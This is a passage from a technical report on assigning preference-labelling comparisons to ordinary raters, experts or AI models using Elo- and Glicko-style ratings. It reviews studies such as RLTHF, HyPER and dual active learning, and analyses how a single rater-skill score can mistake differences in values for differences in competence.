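The rule needs a difficulty rating, but a comparison has none until people have labelled it. Glicko would give a new comparison a rating of 1500 and an RD of 350. With that much uncertainty, the forecast is 75% for the ordinary rater and 88% for the expert. These forecasts are the same for every new comparison, so the rule sends all of them to the $105 expert if V is $50 and none if V is $40.

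Escalation avoids this by collecting cheap labels first. In its simplest form, two ordinary raters label every comparison and an expert decides the ones they disagree on. The next table applies this method to an invented dataset in which 80% of the comparisons have a difficulty of 1300, 10% have a difficulty of 1700 and 10% have a difficulty of 2300.

| Who labels | Accuracy | Cost per comparison, expert at $105 an hour | Cost per comparison, expert at $350 an hour |
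|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary rater | 81.6% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Three ordinary raters, majority | 88.7% | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Expert on everything | 91.3% | $10.50 | $35.00 |
| Two ordinary raters, expert if they disagree | 91.3% | $12.80 | $19.32 |

Escalation matches the expert's accuracy because most of the dataset is easy, and when two ordinary raters agree on an easy comparison, they are right 98% of the time. It costs 45% less than sending everything to the $350 expert. If the expert charges $105, however, escalation costs more than sending everything to the expert, because two ordinary labels already cost nearly as much as one expert label.

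Disagreement is also a crude measure of difficulty. The two raters disagree on 21% of the comparisons at 1300, 47% of those at 1700 and 50% of those at 2300. Their disagreement therefore separates easy comparisons from the rest, but it barely separates comparisons where an expert helps from those where nobody can. Half of the impossible comparisons reach the expert, who is right on 53% of them.

Persuasive mistakes cause a different failure. If ordinary raters are right 40% of the time, two of them will both choose the wrong response in 36% of cases and the right one in 16%. So when they agree, they are wrong more than two thirds of the time, and the expert never sees the comparison. A project can find such cases only by sending the expert some comparisons on which everyone agreed.

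A model can supply one of the two first labels. If it is as accurate as an ordinary rater, makes its mistakes independently and costs almost nothing, the escalation costs in the table fall to $7.80 and $14.32, so escalation costs less than the expert at both rates. Independence is doubtful, since a fluent error may mislead both the model and the rater. The model's uncertainty is a weaker signal that a comparison is hard than its disagreement with a person, because what is hard for a model can be easy for people, and vice versa. The rater should not see the model's label before choosing one, so that the two labels remain separate evidence.

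Another approach is to predict difficulty from the comparison itself. Sarkar and Cooper (2017), in *Level Difficulty and Player Skill Prediction in Human Computation Games*, tried this with Paradox, the puzzle game in which Cooper and colleagues had rated players against levels. They recruited 150 people on Mechanical Turk, kept the 99 who had finished the tutorial and played enough, and computed Glicko-2 ratings for them and for 50 levels. They predicted each level's rating from 14 properties of the underlying logic problem, such as the average number of variables per clause, and each player's rating from the time taken, number of moves and surplus score in the tutorial.

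| Prediction | Typical error for levels | Typical error for players |
|---|---|---|
| Default rating of 1500 | 404 | 211 |
| Average of the other ratings | 412 | 198 |
| Linear regression | 359 | 195 |
| Gaussian process regression | 319 | 197 |

The best prediction for levels cut the error by 21%. If we treat these errors as standard deviations, the 14 properties give about as much information as 1.3 labels from an evenly matched rater with the guessing floor. This is useful when a comparison will get only three labels, and it adds no cost per comparison. But the remaining error of 319 points is still larger than the gap between the ordinary rater and the expert. For players, predictions from the tutorial were hardly better than using the average. Preference data would also need different features, since a prompt with two responses has no clauses to count.

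Response times add a little information to the first label. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), people often answer faster when their preference is stronger, but response times also depend on the rater's usual speed and the length of the text. The method therefore compares times only within groups, such as the labels of a single rater. On synthetic data with simulated response times, a reward model trained this way needed 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary one. For routing, a project could escalate labels that took a rater unusually long for a text of that length. The simulations didn't test this use, and it would miss persuasive mistakes, which people may choose quickly and confidently.

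### Choosing the comparison and the rater together

So far the aim has been to get each label right. But developers usually want labels to train a reward model, and some correct labels barely improve it. Active learning chooses the labels that are expected to improve the model most.

The simplest version chooses which responses to compare. If p is the current forecast probability that response A beats response B, the expected information is roughly p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) used this rule to pair 100 simulated responses over several rounds. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better. All the simulated raters were alike, so it didn't matter which rater got which comparison.

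Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) choose the comparison and the rater together in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They run each response through a language model without its last layer, which gives a list of numbers called features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and they estimate the weights from the labels. Let z be the difference between the two responses' features. The forecast p comes from the hybrid formula given earlier, except that the rater's discrimination β may vary by topic.

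A matrix H records how precisely the labels so far determine the weights. Each new label adds β² × p × (1 − p) × zzᵀ to H. The method calculates the new matrix for every available pairing of a comparison with a rater. It picks the pairing that gives the largest determinant, because a larger determinant means a smaller region in which the true weights probably lie. This is called D-optimal design. After each label, the method re-estimates the weights and chooses again.

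A standard identity for determinants reduces the choice to one score:

β² × p × (1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z.

The last factor is the variance of the estimated gap between the two responses. If most labels so far have compared a long response with a short one, the weight on length is already well estimated, so a comparison between responses that differ in accuracy will score higher. The other factors measure how much this rater's choice would reveal about the gap.

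Liu and colleagues prove that the most skilled rater isn't always the most informative. The earlier example of raters with β = 1 and β = 3 shows why.

| Gap in reward | Accuracy with β = 1 | Accuracy with β = 3 | β² × p × (1 − p) with β = 1 | β² × p × (1 − p) with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 57% | 0.249 | 2.20 |

When the gap is 2, the weaker rater's label carries nearly five times as much information as the stronger rater's. The stronger rater will almost certainly choose the better response, so that label adds little. How often the weaker rater makes mistakes helps show how large the gap is, because a larger gap would make mistakes rarer. For any gap, the best rater under this formula is one who gets the comparison right about 92% of the time.

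The cost rule sends the expert the comparison with a gap of 2, where accuracy rises by 12 points, rather than the near tie, where it rises by 5. The D-optimal method sends the expert the near tie instead. A project should use the cost rule if its goal is a clean dataset, and the D-optimal method if its goal is precise reward weights from a limited budget.

Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't support their conclusion that people from other fields can provide valuable insights on legal questions, so a project shouldn't ask only lawyers. In their model, everyone ranks the responses by the same reward, and the weaker rater helps only because that person's exact error rate at each reward gap is known. If β is wrong, the gap estimated from that person's mistakes will be wrong too. The method remained stable in a simulation where they added random amounts to the values of β used for choosing raters,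 but these errors only made raters look better than they were.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated data, with 10,000 possible comparisons, 20 raters and a budget of 1,000 labels. They then tested it on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with a budget of 5,000 labels. In the PRISM test, the reward model picked one of the two to four responses to each question, and the table gives the average score people had given its picks. The batch size is the number of labels the method chose before updating its estimates.

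| What the method chooses | Error in the weights, simulation | Score on PRISM, batches of 50 | Score on PRISM, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison and rater | 1.25 | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Comparison only | 1.48 | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Rater only | 2.16 | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.71 | 69.27 |

In the simulation, choosing the comparisons mattered most. On PRISM, choosing only the comparisons did worse than choosing at random, and choosing only the raters did better in one test and slightly worse in the other. Choosing both was best throughout, but its statistically significant lead over random choice on PRISM was only 1.0 points in one test and 0.5 in the other. The simulated data had 5 features and followed the method's assumptions exactly, while the PRISM data had 3,072 features. Nobody knows how well a weighted sum of those features captures what people want.

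The "raters" on PRISM were 14 groups of people, each with an estimated β for each of 22 topics. To fix the scale, Liu and colleagues set β to 1 for every group on the first topic, though fixing one group's value would have been enough. By fixing all 14, they assumed that the groups are equally reliable on that topic, and any error in that assumption carries over to the estimates for the other 21.

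### How routing distorts the ratings

Routing determines which results the rating system receives, and the system uses those results to route the next comparison, so errors can compound.

Under plain Elo, an impossible comparison that goes to experts rated 1800 ends up rated near 1800 itself. If the project then uses the floor-corrected formula to route it, the forecast is 75% for an expert and 58% for an ordinary rater. Because of that 17-point gain, the rule keeps sending the comparison to experts, who keep guessing. The experts' ratings fall as the comparison's rises. Using the floor in the updates as well as the forecasts prevents this.

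Strict routing also splits the labels into two pools, ordinary raters with easy comparisons and experts with hard ones. Without overlap, their Elo scales can drift apart. New comparisons start at 1500 in both pools. If those in the expert pool belong at 1800, an expert rated 1800 has a forecast of 92% on each but a true chance of 75%. With K = 24, the expert loses about 4 points on average from the first label on each comparison. After a few months, the experts may look ordinary because the project gave them only hard comparisons.

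Ratings can spread too far even when everyone remains connected. Educational software that uses Elo, the subject of *Keeping Elo alive*, usually gives students exercises that match their ability. If a student and an exercise are both rated 1800, with K = 24 and the plain formula, the winner rises to 1812 and the loser falls to 1788. If the average of all ratings is 1500, the sum of their squared distances from it rises from 180,000 to 180,288, whichever side wins. Every game between equally rated opponents therefore widens the spread of ratings. Games between unequally rated opponents can correct this, because overstretched ratings produce more upsets than the formula predicts, and each upset pulls the two ratings together. Close matching removes most of these corrections because it leaves few such games.

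*Tracking with (Un)Certainty* shows the effect in a simulation with 200 players and 50 items. The software chose items that players would answer correctly about half the time, and K was equivalent to about 43 Elo points. All ratings started equal. Their variance reached the true value after about a fifth of the games and kept rising. Bolsinova, a methodologist at Tilburg University, describes the same drift, in which high abilities and difficulties gradually rise and low ones gradually fall.

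According to *Tracking a multitude of abilities as they develop*, the ratings keep their order, but forecast probabilities above one half become too high and those below it too low. This affects the cost rule, which depends on the size of the gap between raters. If inflation widens the gap between the ordinary rater and the expert from 300 to 390 rating points, the largest predicted gain rises from 20 to 25 percentage points, and the project hires experts who aren't worth their price. The effect is probably weaker in labelling than in schools, since the rule doesn't try to match raters with comparisons of equal rating.

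The order can also be wrong if the formula doesn't fit the data. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all of them. Elo still predicted well when data were scarce. On tennis, with about 52 matches per player, its average log loss was 0.624, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% gives 0.693. A model that gives each player several numbers scored 0.637, and one that tracks every pair of players separately scored 0.682. On the card game Hearthstone, with more than 4,600 games for each type of deck, both of the more complex models beat Elo slightly. Preference labelling is much closer to the tennis case, or even sparser, so a simple model will often forecast better than a complicated one even when it is wrong.

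However, Tang and colleagues give an example with five players in which selective matching reverses a ranking even with unlimited data. Player 2 is better than player 3 and would win 60% of their games, but they never meet. Player 2 plays only the champion, who nearly always wins, and player 4, whom player 2 beats 70% of the time. Player 3 plays only player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of the time. Players 4 and 5 are almost even when they meet, so Elo predicts that player 3 would nearly always beat player 4 too, although the true rate is only 60%. As a result, Elo rates player 3 about 645 points above player 2.

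The same problem can affect raters. A rater who gets only comparisons that suit them may end up ranked far above a better rater with a mixed workload, and more labels of the same kind won't correct the error. But Tang and colleagues prove that if players meet at random, Elo's long-run order is the order of average win rates.

### Keeping the ratings usable

The most direct fix is to assign some comparisons at random, say one in ten, regardless of the ratings. This keeps the pools connected and gives overrated raters' ratings a chance to fall. It also lets the project check how much the experts add. If an ordinary rater and an expert both label 400 random comparisons with reference answers, the project can measure a gain of 10 points to within about 6 points either way. The drawback is that some of the random labels will be worse than routed ones.

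Shared anchor comparisons need fewer labels. The project gives every rater some of the same comparisons, whose difficulty ratings are already well estimated and no longer updated. Similarly, *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixing the scale of the items on the learning platform Prowise Learn solved the problem of drifting item ratings. With the guessing floor included, 40 labels on anchors evenly matched to a rater estimate that rater's skill with a standard error of about 95 points. The anchors should therefore cover the range of raters' skill, so that each rater has some that are evenly matched.

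The third repair is to log the probability of every assignment when making it. *A Rasch Model and Rating System for Continuous Responses* describes Urnings, a rating system designed to avoid Elo's inflated variance, and *Tracking a multitude of abilities as they develop* shows how such a log corrects it for adaptive selection. After each response, Urnings proposes new ratings and asks how likely the software would have been to choose this pairing under them. It accepts the new ratings with probability

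min(1, chance of this pairing under the new ratings / chance under the old ratings).

If an update would lower the chance of a pairing from 4% to 3%, the system accepts the update three times in four. Updates that push a matched pair apart make the pairing less likely, so the system rejects some of them, which counteracts the widening. Bolsinova has also proposed a modified Elo that stops the drift.

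Logged probabilities can even rescue raw accuracy. Ruth, the better rater, looked worse than Omar because she did most of the hard comparisons. Suppose their project had 200 easy and 200 hard comparisons, and its software sent each easy one to Omar with a 90% chance and to Ruth with a 10% chance, and each hard one the other way round. Dividing each label by the logged chance of its assignment makes Ruth's 20 easy labels count as 200 and her 180 hard labels count as 200. Her accuracy becomes

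(19/0.1 + 126/0.9)/400 = 82.5%,

and Omar's becomes

(144/0.9 + 10/0.1)/400 = 65%.

This puts them in the right order without anyone having to estimate the difficulty of any comparison. The estimate for Omar is rough because half of it depends on only 20 hard labels, and it could be off by about 11 points either way. If the software had sent him no hard comparisons, there would be no hard labels to reweight and no way to estimate from the log how he would have done on them.

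## What tests of routing have found

Routing hard comparisons to experts helps only if experts label them better than ordinary raters do. In an earlier example, the expected gain ranged from 4 to 20 percentage points depending on the formula, so a project can't rely on a model to estimate how much an expert adds.

### Do experts label hard comparisons better?

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023), Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues note that annotators and researchers in three well-known RLHF projects disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If we count the researchers as experts, this shows that experts label differently, but not that they label better. Suppose the two groups disagree 30% of the time and make mistakes independently. The researchers could be right 90% of the time and the annotators 75%, or the other way round, or both could be right about 82% of the time. To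 find out which, we need a reference answer from neither group.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a reference answer for legal work, where expertise ought to matter. They had Claude Opus 4.6 do 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or redrafting an indemnification clause. They instructed the model to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and completeness, and used the intended order of quality as the reference answer. The raters were 51 practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience (median 10). Eleven worked at two large American law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40.

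The lawyers' 1,530 preference labels matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. This is low partly because Yang and colleagues deliberately chose subtle differences in quality. But GPT-5.4, which they used to check the outputs, preferred the excellent version to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs and the good one to the intermediate one in 67 of 100. The model therefore did about as well on neighbouring quality levels alone as the lawyers did on a mix that also included pairs with the widest gap.

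Length complicates the result further, since the better outputs were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which the worse output was rewritten to reverse the difference in length. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it. If that share applies to all the labels, length accounts for about 11 of the 17 points above chance. A thorough legal analysis takes space, so the lawyers may have been right to prefer longer answers.

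Pooling the labels helped a lot. Each pairing of quality levels received an average of 17 labels per task, and the pooled rankings had a mean correlation of 0.908 with the intended order. If 17 raters are each right 67% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 93% of the time. Escalation usually adds a single expert label, which would be wrong about a third of the time if the expert were also 67% accurate.

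*JudgmentBench* had no group of non-lawyers, so it can't show how much legal training adds. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work by Sims and others in which novice and experienced raters made comparative judgments of similar reliability and validity. A project should therefore measure how much its experts help on its own comparisons before paying for many of their labels.

### Sending comparisons to a person or a model

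In some of the tests closest to the method, the choice is between a person and a language model instead of between two people. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, collected both kinds of label for more than 10,000 comparisons in MultiPref, the dataset Huang and colleagues later used to estimate rater reliability. The method in *Hybrid Preferences*, HyPER, looks for the mix of human and model labels that would train the best reward model.

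Trying every mixture would take far too long, so HyPER predicts how well each one will do. Miranda (2024) describes the method in *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post about the work. The researchers trained reward models on various mixtures and scored them on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They then fitted a quadratic regression that predicts the score from the number of human-labelled comparisons with particular features, such as a long prompt or two similar responses. This let them predict scores for many more mixtures without training on them, and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

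Reward models trained on the best mixtures of human and model labels scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on either kind alone. On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat human labels alone. The gain was smaller, 2% to 3%, when the reward models had to pick the best of several responses on other benchmarks. HyPER chose its mixtures by predicting RewardBench scores, so the smaller gain is probably a better guide to what a project should expect.

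Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple comparisons may not need a person, while complex ones may be just as hard for people as for the model. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an expert added most to comparisons of moderate difficulty. However, HyPER treats people as a single source of labels and directly estimates how much a human label is worth for a given kind of comparison, without estimating each rater's skill or each comparison's difficulty.

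Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, reserve human effort for comparisons that a model has probably labelled wrongly. Their method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The method ranks the comparisons by how far the response GPT-4o chose outscores the one it rejected. At the top of the ranking, GPT-4o's label is usually right.
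3. At the very bottom, the reward model strongly prefers the rejected response, so the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the comparisons just above these.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each typically repeated four times, and on GPT-4o's most trustworthy labels. The ranking then starts again.

The score gap is a rough measure of how doubtful each label is. The method doesn't estimate rater skill, because it assumes that whoever labels the doubtful comparisons gets them right.

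Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 161,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, 93,000 comparisons of summaries. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy on separate test comparisons rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1 point on HH-RLHF and 2 on TL;DR.

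They also trained language models on the resulting labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging responses to 4,000 new prompts, preferred each model's response to one from a model without preference training.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
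| All human, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF did best on both datasets, but its lead of about 2 points over the corrected human labels is close to what chance could produce with 4,000 prompts.

Xu and colleagues used human labels from existing datasets rather than collecting new ones for this experiment. They first trained a reward model on all of these labels and reversed every label that differed from its prediction, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then used these "corrected" labels both as the answers people would give and as the reference answers. This is a serious problem because it means the simulated human rater was never wrong.

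They made the correction because human mistakes are mixed in with the hard comparisons that RLTHF sends to people. A real project would face the same problem, and RLTHF would repeat each mistaken label four times in the training data. The correction also relied on every human label in the dataset, not just 6% or 7% of them. The experiment shows that human effort helps more on doubtful comparisons than on random ones if people answer them reliably, but it doesn't show that they do.

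In RLTHF, five rounds with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. When Xu and colleagues stopped repeating the human labels and excluding the more doubtful model labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%. A test of a routing method can therefore show almost no gain, even if the method finds the right comparisons, when training gives the new labels too little weight.

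### Combining human and AI judgments

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed the same kind of division for overseeing advanced AI. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people will find it harder to check AI systems' work as the tasks become more complex, but that using AI raters alone has drawbacks too. Since people and AI have different strengths, a combination could be more accurate than either. In what they call hybridization, people and AI systems judge each case separately, and the project combines the judgments according to who is likely to be better on that case. (They also propose giving human raters an AI assistant, which could point out flaws in a response.)

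*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) explains that routing works only if people and AI make different mistakes and the project has some way to exploit the difference. A person who is right 80% of the time adds nothing to an AI with the same accuracy if both fail on the same cases.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the Google DeepMind team found that combining human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence was more accurate on fact-checking than using either kind of rating alone. The paper also warns that much of the basic research on delegation ignores how the system affects the people in it. For example, raters who notice that they receive only difficult cases may slow down, lose confidence or start guessing. An estimate of their accuracy from an ordinary mix of cases would then no longer apply.

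*Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a later test on a wider range of tasks, found a much smaller gain from routing. Its system calibrates confidence scores so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, then compares the scores with thresholds to choose the human or the AI answer for each case. This forecasts success on each case directly, without separate numbers for skill and difficulty. On 1,886 items that tested knowledge, factuality, long-context reasoning and the detection of deception, the basic combination was right 69.3% of the time and the AI alone 68.9%, a difference of about 8 items.

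Routing could improve accuracy only a little, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items. A perfect routing rule would have reached 77.8% accuracy, and the actual rule captured about a twentieth of the possible improvement. The rule couldn't use the AI's confidence to identify the cases where people would have done better, because a rule based on confidence leaves a case with the model when the model is confidently wrong.

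Some of the researchers have since left Google DeepMind to continue this work at Sampura Research, a nonprofit whose first goal is to build better judges from people and AI.

### Choosing among simulated raters

Other researchers have studied how to choose between individual raters, but only in simulation. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) simulated 21 raters whose discrimination β ranged from 0 to 4. The raters compared restaurants that varied in cleanliness, spiciness and suitability for vegans, and the method had to learn how much each feature mattered. For each random pair of restaurants, it calculated how much each rater's answer would reduce the error in its estimates on average, and asked the rater with the largest expected reduction.

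After 100 questions, this method had learned the weights more accurately than either choosing raters at random or always asking the most reliable one. As with the D-optimal method, the most skilled rater wasn't always the most informative. Barnett and colleagues also found that the best choice of rater changes over time. The method started with reliable raters, who could establish which features were good or bad, and later moved to less reliable raters, whose occasional mistakes helped measure how good or bad those features were. The researchers gave the method every rater's skill in advance, and it inferred the difficulty of a comparison from its current estimate of the gap between the restaurants.

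Freedman and colleagues extended the problem by letting the system also decide when to ask. In their main simulation, the system recommends conferences to a student and can spend a day asking one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. They ran the simulation 25 times on each of 20 versions of the problem, for 1,000 steps each time. A system that chose the professor earned more reward and learned the papers' relevance more accurately than one assigned a professor at random.

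However, random choice was an easy baseline to beat, because it sent two thirds of the questions to two professors whose answers were nearly random. Their β values were 0 and 0.01, while the third professor's was 50. In the paper's worked example, the professor with a β of 0.01 would prefer the more relevant kind of paper only 52% of the time even when the gap was widest, while the professor with a β of 50 would almost never be wrong. The system also chose the professor before it knew which papers they would compare, so the experiment tested the choice of rater but not the matching of raters to comparisons.

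The main simulation took each professor's β as given, but the paper also proposes a way to estimate it. If every rater judges the same pair many times, how often each one chooses the better option gives their β relative to the others'. In a test with two simulated raters, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25 on a scale where the better rater scores 1. The method would be harder to use with real raters, who would probably remember their first answer when they saw the same comparison again.

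### Matching players to puzzles with Glicko-2

Human computation games have come closest to using Glicko as this report describes, rating both people and tasks. Cooper and colleagues showed that such ratings could predict who would complete a level of Paradox. *Engagement Effects of Player Rating System-Based Matchmaking for Level Ordering* (Sarkar, Williams and colleagues, 2017) then used them to choose a player's next level.

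They first had 98 people play, and computed Glicko-2 ratings for 33 levels. Another 294 people then completed the experiment with the levels either in random order, sorted from easiest to hardest, or matched to their current rating. The matching rule gave a new player levels they had about an 88% chance of completing, and lowered this target as their rating rose. Players could skip levels and could leave after skipping three, and their pay didn't depend on how many levels they completed.

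| Order of levels | Players | Levels attempted | Levels completed | Rating of hardest level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 116 | 4 | 2 | 1431 |
| Easiest first | 99 | 7 | 6 | 1249 |
| Matched by rating | 79 | 7 | 5 | 1431 |

The last three columns give the median player's result, and the last one leaves out players who completed nothing. Players completed more levels with matching than with random order, and harder levels than when they started with the easiest. Total time spent on the levels didn't differ significantly between the groups. But starting with the easiest levels did as well as matching in the number of levels completed, and it doesn't require rating the players.

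Sarkar and Cooper (2019), in *Using a Disjoint Skill Model for Game and Task Difficulty*, compared two versions of a game in which players jump over hazards while collecting items that belong in a particular shop, such as a grocery. One version kept separate Glicko-2 ratings for jumping and for sorting items, and chose the level and the sorting task independently. The other rated only jumping and tied each level to a fixed task.

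Among 279 players, the largest sorting task completed averaged 4.0 items for those with separate ratings and 2.9 for those without. This may be partly because players with separate ratings could reach a large task without first getting through the difficult levels. The number of wrong items collected, the closest measure here to labelling errors, averaged 16.1 with separate ratings and 17.3 without, a difference far from statistically significant.

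These results don't carry over easily to preference labels because the games have a different aim. Volunteers leave if the puzzles are boring or frustrating, so a good match keeps them playing and gives them the hardest puzzles they can manage. A failed attempt at a Paradox level does little harm, since the software detects that the player hasn't reached the target score and can offer the level to someone else. But a wrong preference label looks like a right one, so it goes into the training data. A project that gave every rater comparisons they had an 88% chance of getting right might keep its raters happy, but it would still have to accept a 12% error rate or pay for more labels.

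### What a direct trial would need

None of these studies rated people and comparisons together, used the ratings to assign preference labels, and then measured whether the labels improved. A trial that did so would have to compare routing with majority voting, the simplest alternative, at the same cost.

Suppose an ordinary label costs $5 and an expert label $35, as in the earlier example, and the budget is $15 per comparison. A majority vote can use three ordinary labels. For the same money, routing can buy two ordinary labels for every comparison and an expert label for one in seven. The project would assign each comparison at random to one of three groups:

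- Three ordinary raters label it, and the majority decides.
- Two ordinary raters label it, and Glicko-style ratings determine whether an expert does too.
- Two ordinary raters label it, and an expert labels a random one in seven.

The random expert group shows whether the ratings themselves are useful, since experts might improve the labels wherever they are sent. The routing group's budget also has to cover any extra labels the project buys to establish the ratings.

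The reference answers can't come from the same experts, or an expert's label would be right by definition. Suitable comparisons include runnable programs, provable mathematical answers, and factual claims with reliable records. They should include some persuasive mistakes, which can lead both majority voting and escalation to the wrong label. The answers must stay hidden from the rating system, apart from a separate set used to calculate the ratings. If majority voting is right 88% of the time and routing 91%, each group needs about 1,600 comparisons with hidden answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

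The project should also train a reward model on each group's labels and test all three models on comparisons that none of the groups labelled. Routing could correct many labels without improving the reward model much, if the model could learn most of the same things from the other comparisons. Training each model several times from different random starting points would show how much of any difference is due to chance. The training procedure should be the same for all three groups, since in the RLTHF experiment a change in how the labels were used removed nearly all of the gain.

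## What one skill score does when raters want different things

A fair trial of routing needs comparisons with provable answers, but many comparisons that developers want labelled have no such answer. Suppose a project has a batch of them like the earlier question about physically disciplining a pet. In each one, the first response declines to help and the second answers the question. Seventy percent of the raters think an assistant should decline such requests (value A), and 30% think it should answer them (value B). Everyone reads carefully and follows their own value 90% of the time. A rater picked at random then chooses the A response with probability

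0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The project has no answer key, so it uses the majority label as the reference answer. In a large panel the majority always favours A, so A raters match it 90% of the time and B raters 10%, although both groups are equally careful. With a panel of only five other raters, the majority favours A 78% of the time, and the match rates are 72% and 28%. The B raters score low for the same reason as the outvoted expert earlier, except that here nobody has made a factual mistake.

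The comparisons look moderately hard because only 66% of all labels match the large panel's majority. If the raters average 1500, the floor-corrected Elo formula rates each comparison at about 1630. The formula then predicts that an expert at 1800 is 20 percentage points more likely to match the majority than an ordinary rater at 1500, which is almost the largest gap it can predict between those two ratings. A project that follows the cost rule will therefore send these comparisons to its experts first.

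If the project chooses its experts by rating, nearly all of them will be A raters, and the table assumes that all of them are. The last column gives the reward difference that a Bradley-Terry model would fit to the resulting labels.

| Who decides the label | Share of labels for the A response | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| One random rater | 66% | 0.66 |
| Majority of five random raters | 78% | 1.27 |
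| One top-rated rater | 90% | 2.20 |
| Majority of three top-rated raters | 97% | 3.55 |

Sending the batch to top-rated raters more than triples the gap, although no rater's preferences have changed. Even without routing, the gap of 0.66 would tilt the language model towards declining, so routing isn't the only source of the bias. But routing removes most of the evidence that nearly a third of the raters disagreed.

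The damage spreads to comparisons that do have a right answer. Suppose that one comparison in five is contested, and that the majority is right on all the others. A B rater who gets 95% of the others right matches the majority on

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 78%

of all comparisons. An A rater who gets only 75% of the others right also scores 78%. The project will therefore prefer almost any A rater to this B rater when it needs someone to check a proof.

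### Why more labels don't help

The models described so far explain a label by the rater's skill, the comparison's difficulty or the gap in quality between the responses. None of them has a term for what a rater wants. If B raters consistently choose differently from the majority, the models can fit their labels only by giving these raters low skill. A hundred times as many labels would make the skill estimates more precise and shrink the B raters' RDs, but the ratings would still be misleading.

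The overall figure of 66% could also come from a near tie in which every rater leans slightly towards A. With one label per comparison and no record of who gave it, a project can't distinguish this from a split, but it can with repeated labels from the same people. Out of 20 such comparisons, a typical rater would choose the A response about 13 times in the near-tie case. In the split, a typical rater who prefers A would choose it 18 times, and a typical rater who prefers B would choose it twice. But a model with one skill score per rater represents that difference in preference as a difference in competence.

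Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of the problem in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. They call it annotator misspecification, meaning that the model rests on a wrong assumption about how raters produce their labels. In their example, one rater likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. Each comparison goes to one of them at random, and nobody records which. Given iced and lukewarm coffee, the first rater picks iced and the second picks lukewarm. Their strong preferences cancel out in the pooled labels, so the model learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater likes.

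Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in a language model. They simulated one rater who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones, who together labeled 32,768 pairs. After training on these labels, the model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater would have. When a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. The researchers also tried to separate the two raters' preferences without knowing who had given which label, which worked for the coffee but not for the sentences.

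Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that pooling labels from raters with different utilities can leave some error in any reward model that gives each response a single score. Suppose three people rank three responses as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Each person is consistent, but in the pooled votes response 1 beats response 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A Bradley-Terry model fits these votes best by giving all three responses the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair.

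Less extreme disagreements cause errors too. Suppose the responses to the pet question are a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer. A raters prefer the more cautious of two neighbouring responses 90% of the time, and B raters do so 10% of the time. Pooled, they choose the more cautious one 66% of the time at each step. If each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model, A raters choose the refusal over the full answer 99% of the time and B raters 1%, so the pooled rate is 70%. A single score fitted to the two 66% figures would predict 79%. Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of this discrepancy but would not remove it.

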